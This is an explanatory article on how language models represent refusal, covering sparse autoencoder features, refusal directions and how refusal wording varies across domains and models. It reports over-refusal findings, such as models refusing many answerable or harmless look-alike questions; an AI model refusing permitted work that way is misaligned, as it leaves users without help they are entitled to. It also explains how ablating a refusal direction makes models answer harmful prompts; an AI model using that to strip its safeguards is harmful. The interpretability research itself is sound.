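# Refusal Features in Sparse Autoencoders: A Shared Decision to Refuse and Domain-Specific Wording

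## What refusal features are and what the hypothesis claims

Refusal features are components of a large language model's internal state that researchers have linked to refusing requests, mostly using a tool called the sparse autoencoder. A model trained as an assistant may refuse because an answer could cause harm, because it lacks an ability or fact it needs, or because the request leaves something out. The wording also varies with the request. A refusal to help with a burglary tends to include a sentence about the law, while a refusal to describe a photograph may include a remark that the model handles only text.

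One hypothesis about these features is that a model computes the decision to refuse in the same way whatever the request is about, and that the subject matter shapes only the expression of the refusal. The refusal decision, also called refusal intent, is the model's internal commitment to decline. "Intent" here never refers to what the user wants. Refusal expression is the wording, tone and stated reason the model gives when it refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a version of the hypothesis in which all the kinds of refusal they studied share a core of features. Their version also includes a long tail of features that go with particular styles and subjects, and most of the dispute is about what this tail does.

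### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model that several refusal studies use, has 3,584 numbers per token. Each layer of the model adds its output to these numbers, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written *x* below, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

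Most refusal studies take *x* at the end of the prompt, from the last token or tokens before the answer begins. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives three reasons for this choice: the activation there summarises the whole prompt, the model has not yet produced a word, and at the last layer a single linear step turns the activation into scores for the first token of the answer. Joad and colleagues treat this position as the model's decision state. However, a feature active there may be involved in recognising the request, deciding whether to refuse, or preparing the first sentence, and the position alone does not show which.

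### Sparse autoencoders

The separate numbers in *x* mean little taken one at a time, because a model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite *x* as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. It does so in three steps:

encode: *a* = *Wx* + *b*

sparsify: *f* = *S*(*a*)

decode: *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

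The matrix *W* and the constants *b* turn the activation into one score per feature (many papers call a feature a "latent"). The function *S* sets nearly all the scores to zero: a Top-k SAE keeps the *k* largest, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a threshold learned for each feature. The resulting score for feature *i* is its activation strength, *f*ᵢ. The direction *d*ᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, as long as *x*, and feature *i* adds it to the rebuilt activation *x̂* in proportion to *f*ᵢ. The term *c* is a constant. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write *x* = *x̂* + *ε*, where *ε* is the error. Training reduces the error while a constraint keeps the number of active features low.

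The number of features active at a time varies between SAEs. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and allowed 32 of them to be active at a time. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used an SAE for Gemma with about 16,000 features, of which about 91 are active on average.

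An invented example with four numbers in place of 3,584 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is (3.1, 9.8, 11.0, 4.2), the constant *c* is zero, and three features are active:

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Refusal | 10 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 6, 8, 0) |
| Legal wording | 5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 3, 4) |
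| Sum | | | (3, 10, 11, 4) |

The error is (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2), which has a length of 0.3 against about 15.6 for the activation itself.

The names in the left-hand column are the least reliable part of the table. An SAE gives each feature a direction and a strength, and people or, more often, another language model name the feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Joad and colleagues found that one feature received a label about missing or external content when they examined prompts of all kinds, but a label about malware and doxxing when they examined only prompts about crime.

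"Refusal feature" has no single definition. Joad and colleagues rank features by the share of refused harmful prompts that activate them minus the share of answered harmless prompts that do. A feature that only detects harmful content would score well even if it played no part in refusing. O'Brien and colleagues use a causal criterion, under which a feature mediates a behaviour if intervening on the feature reliably changes the behaviour. They add that such a feature need not have a single meaning or be the only one that mediates the behaviour.

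### Refusal directions, steering and ablation

Researchers can also look for refusal without an SAE. They average the activations on prompts that the model refuses, average those on prompts that it answers, and subtract:

*r* = mean(*x* on refused prompts) − mean(*x* on answered prompts)

The result, usually rescaled to length 1, is a refusal direction. Two operations test its effect. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model generates, *x*′ = *x* + *αr*, where *α* sets the strength. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, *x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*. Both have single-feature counterparts, which set *f*ᵢ to a high value for steering or to zero for ablation before decoding.

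The two forms of ablation are not equivalent, so two studies that both report ablating refusal may have removed rather different things. In the example above, setting the refusal feature to zero removes only its own contribution, of length 10, and leaves (3, 4, 3, 4). Ablating the feature's direction from the rebuilt activation removes 14.8, because the crime and legal-wording features point partly the same way and each add 2.4 along that direction.

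The question of a shared decision to refuse goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggests that refusal is one mechanism, although models refuse for many reasons and in many wordings.

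The way researchers compute the direction may be part of the answer. A difference of averages captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including harmfulness when one set is harmful and the other harmless. Joad and colleagues checked this by computing a second direction from harmless prompts only, comparing those that Gemma wrongly refused with those that it answered. The cosine between this direction and the usual one was about 0.10, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Wrongful refusals give a less stable direction, so noise may explain some of the difference. Even so, a cosine this low is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual direction represents refusal itself.

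### Domain and ground

The domain of a request is its subject matter, such as hate speech, crime or biology. The ground of a refusal is the reason for it: harm, lack of ability, missing information or lack of knowledge. The two can vary independently. In biology, for example, a model might refuse to help culture a dangerous pathogen (harm), to examine a microscope slide (ability), to say whether "it" is contagious when the user has not said what "it" is (missing information), or to report the findings of an obscure paper (knowledge).

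Studies often vary either the domain of a request or the ground for refusing it, and draw conclusions about "categories" or "types" that readers then apply to the other. Yeo and colleagues compared seven categories of harmful behaviour, so the domain changes but the ground stays the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) varies the ground instead, using 213 sets of four prompts that stay close in topic and phrasing. Khindkar and Povarova varied both at once by comparing requests for harmful content with requests about the model itself, such as questions about its hidden instructions.

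Some of the eleven prompt sets used by Joad and colleagues, such as those for hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice, differ mainly in domain. Others, such as incomplete requests or requests for media the model cannot handle, differ in the reason for refusal. To test how much topic explained the differences, the team had a language model label the subject of every prompt and sorted the labels into 18 domains. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and technology and health in ten each, so most of the sets are not strictly domains.

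They also tried changing the ground for refusal while keeping the topic. A language model rewrote the prompts used to derive a refusal direction so that they kept their subject but invited a different kind of refusal, and the team then steered Gemma with the new direction. When the rewriting turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of 50 refusals cited a lack of ability, compared with 6 without steering. Three rewritings towards safety produced gains of only 4 to 7 refusals in 50, which could easily be noise, and two others produced no gain. The large effect suggests that the ground can shape the wording when the topic stays the same. The hypothesis about domains depends on the converse, that the topic shapes the wording when the ground stays the same, which this experiment did not test.

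### Splitting a refusal into two probabilities

A simple identity keeps decision and expression apart. Let *p* be a prompt, *y* a particular refusal text, and *R* the event that the reply is a refusal. Then

P(*y* | *p*) = P(*R* | *p*) × P(*y* | *R*, *p*)

The probability of a given refusal text is the probability of refusing times the probability of that text given refusal. This holds for every model, since a refusal text can only occur when the reply is a refusal, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. It is useful because it identifies the two probabilities to measure. Suppose a warning about the law appears in 45% of replies to each of two prompts. The model might refuse the first prompt 90% of the time and include the warning in 50% of those refusals, and refuse the second 50% of the time and include the warning in 90% of those refusals. Counting warnings would show no difference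 between the prompts, although both probabilities differ.

*R* describes the finished reply, which the opening words don't reliably predict. When Kazei pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, towards refusal on questions it had been answering wrongly, every reply began with a refusal opener, but only about a third turned out to be refusals. The refusal decision is even harder to determine, because it is an internal state that researchers have to infer.

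### Four accounts

In the simplest account, a single general mechanism produces refusals, and the prompt's topic determines their wording. Once the mechanism triggers a refusal, the model writes about burglary in legal terms because the prompt is about burglary, much as it would in an ordinary answer. On this account, no features are specific to how refusals are worded, so steering the same prompt along different refusal directions should produce similarly worded refusals.

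At the other extreme, each domain could have its own mechanism that both decides to refuse and words the refusal. Disabling the mechanism for crime should then leave refusals of hate speech intact. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate circuits for their two kinds of request, mainly because the two sets of features mattered at different depths in the network. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because two detectors could sit at different depths and still feed one shared stage. Late in the network, ablating the features for harmful content also weakened refusals of questions about the model, which is roughly what a shared stage would produce. They used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind for these tests.

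The hypothesis is that the decision to refuse is shared across domains, while the wording of the refusal is specific to each domain. It predicts that changing a domain's features will change the wording of a refusal, P(*y* | *R*, *p*), but leave the probability of refusing, P(*R* | *p*), roughly the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a similar pattern across grounds for refusal, in which the final layers make a shared commitment to refuse specific to the type of refusal.

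In the specific-trigger account, the decision to refuse is still general, but the domain features detect the reason to refuse and do not shape the wording. Weakening a domain's features should then lower P(*R* | *p*) in that domain without changing how the remaining refusals read. Yeo and colleagues interpret their results this way. Across their seven categories, they found 7 features common to all in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing the common features reduced refusal far more than suppressing the category-specific ones, which had little effect in Llama. They infer that the specific features represent harmful concepts, such as violence or drugs, and affect refusal indirectly. However, they held the common features at their original values while suppressing the specific ones, so the specific features could not act through the common ones, as triggers would. Features that only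 shaped wording would have given the same result. Better evidence for triggers comes from their separate finding that suppressing harm-related features weakened the refusal features more than suppressing random ones did.

Three of these accounts include a general decision, so finding features that all refusals share counts against separate mechanisms but does little to distinguish those three. Specific expression and specific triggers can also both be true. The residual stream carries forward what a feature adds to it, so a crime feature could push the model towards refusing at one layer and supply the refusal's vocabulary several layers later. Khindkar and Povarova propose something similar for harmful content, where they think one direction carries both the detection of the category and the words of the refusal. For questions about the model itself, they think the corresponding direction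 carries mostly detection.

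## How the wording of refusals varies

The hypothesis assumes that refusals are worded differently from one domain to another, which researchers can check without looking inside a model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, using a coding scheme from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers do by saying something. They gave 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories to each of 16 models (counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model) and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to code the 3,200 replies.

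The scheme has three layers. The first records whether a reply carries out the request fully, partly or not at all, regardless of what the reply claims to do. The other two layers cover only replies that carry out none of the request, which made up 77% of the total. The figures below count only these replies as refusals. The second layer records the main reason given: ethics, the model's own rules, a lack of capacity, or no reason. The third records whether the refusal is explicit, as in "I can't help with that", or implied. It also records eleven optional features, such as apologies, hedges and offers of other help.

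About 90% of refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% put an explanation before the refusal. The 3% figure is shaky because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-5.5 about such explanations no more often than chance. Ethics was the main reason in 70% of refusals, while 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules, and 1% cited a lack of capacity. Capacity would probably come up more often in a sample that included harmless requests.

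### Differences between domains and between models

Wording varied with domain. Li and colleagues compared the categories by their third-layer features and found five clusters: sexual and violent harms, non-violent misuse, intellectual property, specialised advice, and suicide and self-harm. Refusals about self-harm contained the most sympathy and the most apologies. About 40% of them condemned the request, compared with about 62% of all refusals (an average calculated from per-model rates). Concern for the user appeared in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate speech.

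The differences between models were much larger:

| Model | No reason given | Apology | Condemns the request | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 67% |

These differences also distort comparisons between domains. GPT-4o refused 20% of the prompts for specialised advice, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 80% and usually gave no reason. A pooled rate for that category therefore depends partly on which models refused. The category had only ten prompts, so a comparison within each model would include very few refusals.

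The coding scheme probably understates how much the wording varies, because a refusal that mentions burglary law and one that mentions the dignity of an ethnic group can receive the same codes. However, the simplest account already predicts this kind of variation. Even the sympathy in refusals about self-harm might come from the topic alone.

Some models' refusals hardly vary. Of the GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, 72% were the identical sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." P(*y* | *R*, *p*) in the earlier identity is then almost the same for every prompt, so the half of the hypothesis about expression has little to explain. This doesn't establish the other half, a shared decision to refuse, because separate mechanisms could all produce the same sentence.

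How a model words its refusals affects how to interpret studies of its features. Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, is one of the two models in which Yeo and colleagues compared common and category-specific features. If it was as terse on their prompts, its category-specific features seem more likely to detect harmful concepts than to shape wording, since there was little wording to shape. Li and colleagues did not survey the family of the other model, Gemma-2-2B, so it is unclear how much variation in wording the many studies of Gemma have to account for.

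### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

The stated reason is part of how a refusal is worded, and a model can get it wrong even when it is right to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) separately scored whether models refused when they should and whether they identified the right reason. They took questions that leading models could answer correctly from supplied documents and introduced one of six kinds of defect, such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing fact. Each defect came in three strengths, and a competent model should still answer at the lowest and refuse at the other two. The models had to answer or choose a refusal code that named the defect.

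GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but its accuracy in naming the defect was 54.1%. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that detecting a reason to refuse and categorising it are separate skills. Claude-4-Sonnet did better at both when the question came with a single document, and chose the correct refusal code in 73.0% of the cases that called for one. With several documents its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model on that test, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Models often defaulted to "missing information", which accounted for a quarter of all their choices on the single-document test.

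GPT-4o is less skilled at detecting when to refuse than the first figure suggests, because much of its apparent skill is a general readiness to refuse. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The detection score is an F1 score, which combines the share of necessary refusals that a model makes with the share of its refusals that were necessary. About two thirds of the single-document items call for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 0.80. GPT-4o's error rates imply a score of about 0.85.

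Even a clean dissociation between deciding to refuse and naming the reason would not reveal the model's internal structure. A model could have six independent detectors, one for each defect, and refuse whenever any detector's score exceeds 0.5, naming the defect with the highest score. Given a question with a missing fact, it might score 0.80 for missing information and 0.82 for ambiguity, so it would correctly refuse but give the wrong reason. A model with one shared decision to refuse and a separate, unreliable step for choosing the reason would behave the same way. Naming one of six defects is also harder than choosing between answering and refusing, so we should expect somewhat lower accuracy on naming under any design.

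The result shows that a model can refuse without correctly identifying the reason, so the stated reason is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal. The test varied the reason for refusing rather than the domain, and its fixed codes leave out tone and phrasing, so it provides only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

### Training on stock refusals or on reasons

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that rewording the refusals in a training set had a large effect on which prompts the trained model refused. The effect should be small if models learn the decision to refuse separately from the wording. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier training as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They divided each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining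 what was wrong with the request. They trained versions of each model on different arrangements of the two parts and tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows, with a range where two sets of harmful requests gave different figures:

| Refusals in the training set | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
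|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60% | 2–4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2–6% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4–5% |

Dropping the statement and keeping the rationale raised the share of answered look-alikes by 24 to 32 percentage points in all four models. Rationales cut to a single sentence, about as long as a stock statement, still did much better than the statements, so length does not explain the gain.

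Kim and Kim argue that stock statements teach a model to react to superficial cues. Because every harmful prompt in the training set leads to the same opening words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill". Two variations support this. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share of harmless look-alikes the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase doesn't express a refusal. When they replaced the single stock statement with 15 different ones, the share rose from 39% to 55%. Much of the harm seems to come from repeating the same opening, regardless of its content.

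They also tried to tie refusals to particular words. They trained five models, adding the stock statement only to refusals of prompts that contained one chosen word per model, such as "drug" or "shoot". Each model then answered 3 to 12 fewer of the 50 harmless test prompts containing its word than with rationale-only training. The largest drop was for "money", but the models trained on the other four words also answered 9 fewer of the money prompts, so only 3 of the 12 are specific to the word. The drops for the other words were also modest, at 3 to 8 prompts.

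So the wording of refusals in training can change P(*R* | *p*), the probability of refusing. This counts against the idea that models learn decision and expression independently, but the hypothesis is about the finished model, so it could still be true. Stock statements might make a shared decision easier to set off. The keyword experiment seems to fit the specific-trigger account better, in which a narrow cue leads to a general refusal, although Kim and Kim deliberately built those cues into the training data.

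A model can refuse by giving a rationale without saying that it will not help, so it is wrong to treat the statement as the decision and the rationale as its expression. When asked how to blow up a house, one rationale-only model replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home.

### Partial answers

So far a reply has counted as either a refusal or an answer, and newer training methods deliberately blur that line. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance but withholds dangerous detail. The reward for a reply is

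*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a curt refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a partial answer has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the partial answer. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations, which means that even a complete refusal earns more if it is informative.

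In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was about as safe on malicious prompts as the refusal-trained one, and its safe replies to those prompts scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Partial answers and concrete alternatives get the same score on this scale, so the gain can't be used to tell how many replies were partial answers. OpenAI also used a separate written policy for each category of harm, so GPT-5 may have learned different limits in different domains as well as different wording.

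One GPT-5 reply shows how hard such answers are to classify. A user asked for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material. Before the reply, the model's reasoning included the conclusion that it "must refuse politely". GPT-5 then declined to give the specifications, but recommended safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers. Yuan and colleagues present this as an example of safe-completion, but it would probably count as a refusal with an alternative under Li and colleagues' scheme. In their survey, 4% of all replies were partial answers, but 39% of refusals included some alternative content.

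How refusal is defined can noticeably change the measured refusal rate. Kim and Kim applied two automatic judges to the same replies to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The lenient judge counted 81% of the replies as answers and the strict one 71%, while human raters counted 74%. The strict judge also counted a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted.

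Whether partial answers count as refusals can determine which account an experiment appears to support. Suppose a model fully answers 40 of 100 prompts in some domain, partly answers 35 and fully refuses 25. Weakening the domain's features turns 20 of the full refusals into partial answers. If only full refusals count, the refusal rate falls from 25% to 5%, as the specific-trigger account predicts. If partial answers count too, the rate stays at 60% and only the text changes, which looks like evidence for domain-specific expression.

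Measuring compliance on a scale would avoid the cut-off, but it would not show whether leaving out a detail is part of the decision to refuse or part of how the refusal is worded. OpenAI's policy, for instance, lets a model describe the common methods of car thieves only in broad terms. A model following that policy may have to decide what to withhold several times as it writes, so it may not make a single decision to refuse before choosing its wording.

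## Directions and features compared across refusal categories

If a model makes one kind of decision to refuse, its activations on very different refused requests should have something in common. To look for it, Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of eleven sets of prompts and measured the angles between the directions. They also listed the SAE features most associated with refusal in each set and counted how many features the lists share. The directions differ a good deal between kinds of refusal, while the lists are nearly the same. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals use a common core of features in different proportions. The finding that the directions differ is fairly well supported, but the evidence for a large core is much weaker because the lists could be nearly the same for reasons unrelated to refusal.

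### Eleven sets of prompts

The prompts come from four public benchmarks for testing when models refuse:

| Set | Benchmark | Requests on the refusal side | Number available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | CoCoNot | Treat the model as a person | 1,500 |
| Incomplete | CoCoNot | Leave out something necessary | 1,092 |
| Indeterminate | CoCoNot | Have no knowable answer | 289 |
| Unsupported | CoCoNot | Need media the model can't handle | 1,049 |
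| CoCoNot safety | CoCoNot | Harmful, many kinds | 2,596 |
| Hate speech | SorryBench | Harmful | 50 |
| Crime | SorryBench | Harmful | 190 |
| Inappropriate topics | SorryBench | Harmful or offensive | 150 |
| Unqualified advice | SorryBench | Call for a professional | 50 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard-Mix | Harmful, many kinds | 485 |
| XSTest | XSTest | Harmful | 200 |

XSTest is a test of over-refusal, but its refusal side consists of unsafe prompts, which the team compared with 250 harmless look-alikes.

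The team usually used 32 prompts from the refusal side and 32 harmless ones for each direction. CoCoNot and SorryBench supply no matching harmless prompts, so the team used WildGuard's 430 harmless prompts for those nine sets. Counting WildGuard itself, ten of the eleven sets therefore rely on the same harmless pool. The benchmarks' labels determined which prompts belong on the refusal side, and some of those labels cover replies that few people would call refusals, such as asking for a missing detail, which is usually the right response to an incomplete request.

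The comparisons of directions and features below come from Gemma-2-9B-IT, although the team's steering and ablation experiments also covered Llama and Qwen models.

### Angles between refusal directions

Thirty-two prompts are enough for a stable direction. When the team drew fresh samples from the same set and recomputed the direction, the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.97 to 0.99 for each of the eleven sets, and 0.96 when they sampled from CoCoNot as a whole. The figures for hate speech and unqualified advice are slightly inflated because those sets have only 50 prompts each, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14.

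Directions from different sets are further apart. The closest pair is hate speech and crime, with a cosine of 0.92, and the most distant is incomplete requests and XSTest, at −0.06. The team's clustering split the eleven directions into a group of four for requests that are ill-posed or impossible for the model (humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported) and a group of seven for harm or content policy. The published cosines average 0.64 within the ill-posed group, 0.71 within the content-policy group and 0.42 between the two.

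The directions therefore divide mainly by the reason for refusing. Hate speech and crime are different domains with the same reason for refusal, and their directions are nearly the same, as expected if the domains share a decision to refuse. The directions are still distinguishable, because their cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23°, while the cosine of 0.99 between samples from one set corresponds to about 8°. The remaining difference could come from the topic of the prompts, features that detect the kind of harm, or preparation of the refusal's wording.

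Similarity across grounds is harder to interpret because the sets share a harmless pool. Let *h* and *k* be the average activations on two sets of refused prompts and *b* the average on the harmless prompts, all measured from some common centre. The two directions are *h* − *b* and *k* − *b*. Suppose *h*, *k* and *b* are perpendicular and have the same length *L*, so that the two kinds of refused prompt have nothing in common. Then

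(*h* − *b*)·(*k* − *b*) = *b*·*b* = *L*²

Each direction has length √2 *L*, so their cosine is *L*²/2*L*² = 0.5. The whole similarity comes from subtracting the same *b*.

A related problem is that a CoCoNot direction captures whatever distinguishes CoCoNot's prompts from WildGuard's, such as their length or phrasing, as well as whatever distinguishes refused prompts from answered ones. The published cosines suggest that this matters. Each row below is a set of harmful requests, and the columns are the four ill-posed sets:

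| Harmful set | Humanizing | Incomplete | Indeterminate | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot safety | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Crime (SorryBench) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| XSTest | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

WildGuard and XSTest are the only sets whose harmful and harmless prompts come from the same benchmark, and they have by far the lowest cosine similarity to the ill-posed sets. CoCoNot safety has the highest, and it comes from the same benchmark as all four ill-posed sets. The sets also differ in content, so the benchmark may not explain the whole difference in similarity. But refusals of harmful requests and of ill-posed ones are probably less similar than they appear from the full set of cosines.

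### Harm and refusal in the same contrast

Even within one benchmark, subtracting answered harmless prompts from refused harmful ones mixes harmfulness with refusal. The mixture is easy to write out:

refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)

The first bracket compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. The second compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, all of which the model answers.

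The cosine between the usual direction and the one for wrongly refused harmless prompts is only about 0.10, and noise doesn't seem to explain why it is so low. When the team averaged several estimates of each direction, which should remove much of the noise, the cosine rose only to about 0.12. The direction for the first bracket, where all the prompts are harmful, had a cosine of about 0.47 with the usual direction and about 0.28 with the direction for wrongly refused harmless prompts. If refusing simply added the same vector to the activation for every prompt, the 0.28 would be close to 1.

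One result complicates the conclusion that the usual direction represents harm and not refusal. The team computed another direction from 23 harmless XSTest prompts that Gemma had wrongly refused. Its cosine was about 0.53 with the usual direction but only about 0.15 with the direction for wrongful refusals in the larger pool, so wrongful refusals are not all alike. XSTest's harmless prompts are designed to look harmful, and refusals of them resemble refusals of harmful requests. Gemma may have refused many of the harmless prompts in the larger pool for other reasons, such as a lack of ability, in which case the 0.10 partly reflects different grounds for refusal. The XSTest result still can't separate refusal from perceived harm, because Gemma may have represented the harmful-looking prompts it refused as harmful.

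### Several directions, perhaps one decision

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) give reasons to be careful about inferring separate mechanisms from perpendicular directions. They searched for directions that meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts that it had refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless prompts. They found many such directions, including perpendicular ones, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

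They describe the result as a concept cone. Take *N* perpendicular directions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, each of length 1. The cone contains every combination

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which no *λ* is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in the cone must meet the two conditions, and the team found cones of up to five dimensions. Negative weights are not allowed because a direction pointing the opposite way would weaken refusal.

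The team used harmful and harmless requests without dividing them by category. A model can therefore have several perpendicular refusal directions for harmful requests in general, without any contrast between domains or grounds for refusal. This makes it harder to infer the number of mechanisms from the angles between Joad and colleagues' sets.

Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that perpendicular directions can affect each other. Because later layers are nonlinear, ablating one direction at an early layer may change how strongly the model represents the other in later layers. They introduce a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected across layers. They find several refusal directions that meet this criterion and conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

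That conclusion may be too strong if a "mechanism" includes the decision itself. A model could have two perpendicular refusal directions and refuse whenever the strengths along them add up to more than 10. If a harmful prompt has strengths of 6 and 6, ablating either direction leaves a total of 6, so the model answers. If a harmless prompt has strengths of 1 and 1, adding 10 along either direction gives a total of 12, so the model refuses. Both directions pass both tests, and changing one has no effect on the other, but the model still makes only one decision, based on the sum of the two strengths.

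The search also provides little evidence about wording. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the directions to reproduce refusals that the model had written when steered with an ordinary difference-of-means direction. Every direction had the same target texts, so training would have penalized directions for producing different refusals.

Their comparison of the trained direction with the ordinary difference-of-means direction supports the worry that a difference of means captures more than refusal. Without intervention, Gemma-2-9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score fell to 52.8 after ablation of the difference-of-means direction but only to 56.7 after ablation of the trained one, so the trained direction was at least somewhat more specific to refusal.

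### Counting shared features

Joad and colleagues compared features by ranking them within each set. They used their usual score, which is the share of refused prompts that activate a feature minus the share of answered prompts that do.

Four invented features show how the score works with 32 refused and 32 answered prompts:

| Feature | Active on refused prompts | Active on answered prompts | Score |
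|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 | 0.625 |
| B | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.031 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is a good candidate for a refusal feature. Feature B scores zero even if it activates ten times more strongly on refused prompts, because the score doesn't measure activation strength. Feature D never activates and also scores zero. Feature C ranks above both because of a single prompt.

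The team kept the 1,000 highest-scoring features in each set and compared the eleven lists at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma's 42 layers. They report that 5.36%, 5.45% and 5.38% of the SAE's 16,384 features appear on all eleven lists, which comes to 878, 893 and 882 features. The eleven lists together contain only about 1,200 different features. Two random lists of this length would share about 61 features, so chance can't explain the overlap.

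These totals are too large to fit the team's own counts of the features shared by pairs of lists. A feature on all eleven lists is also on any two of them, so the total can't exceed the smallest overlap between two lists. But the lists for CoCoNot safety and XSTest share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers. An earlier version of the paper, which covered two models, gave the same pairwise counts but totals of 591, 517 and 421, which are compatible with them. Either the newer totals are wrong, or the team recomputed the lists and did not update the pairwise counts.

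The core would be large with either set of totals. In the earlier version, the totals shrank in deeper layers, which Joad and colleagues took as a sign that the core becomes smaller and more specialised there. That would fit a model that decides to refuse first and prepares domain-specific wording later. The newer totals are almost the same at all three layers, so they don't show this trend.

### Why long lists may overlap anyway

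A list of 1,000 features is probably much too long for the data. The SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used for Gemma is about the same size, and about 91 of its features are active at a time. If the same holds here, 32 prompts produce at most about 2,900 activations at the position where the team reads the decision. Many of these come from features that are active on every prompt, because the text at that position is always the same chat formatting. It would be surprising if 1,000 features were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. Larger samples would activate more features, but the team typically used 32 prompts on each side.

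Once the features with positive scores run out, the remaining places go to features that score zero, most of which are never active in that set. The overlap then depends on how the software orders ties. Suppose two sets each have 350 features with positive scores and share none of them. If the software breaks ties by feature number, it fills the other 650 places in both lists with nearly the same low-numbered features, so the lists share about 650 features even though the sets have no refusal features in common.

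The pairwise counts look suspiciously like this. If the overlap reflected a common way of refusing, pairs with similar directions should tend to share more features. At layer 20 they don't:

| Pair of sets | Cosine between directions | Features on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, crime | 0.92 | 951 |
| CoCoNot safety, crime | 0.89 | 789 |
| Indeterminate, unsupported | 0.80 | 842 |
| Humanizing, XSTest | 0.24 | 936 |
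| Incomplete, XSTest | −0.06 | 849 |

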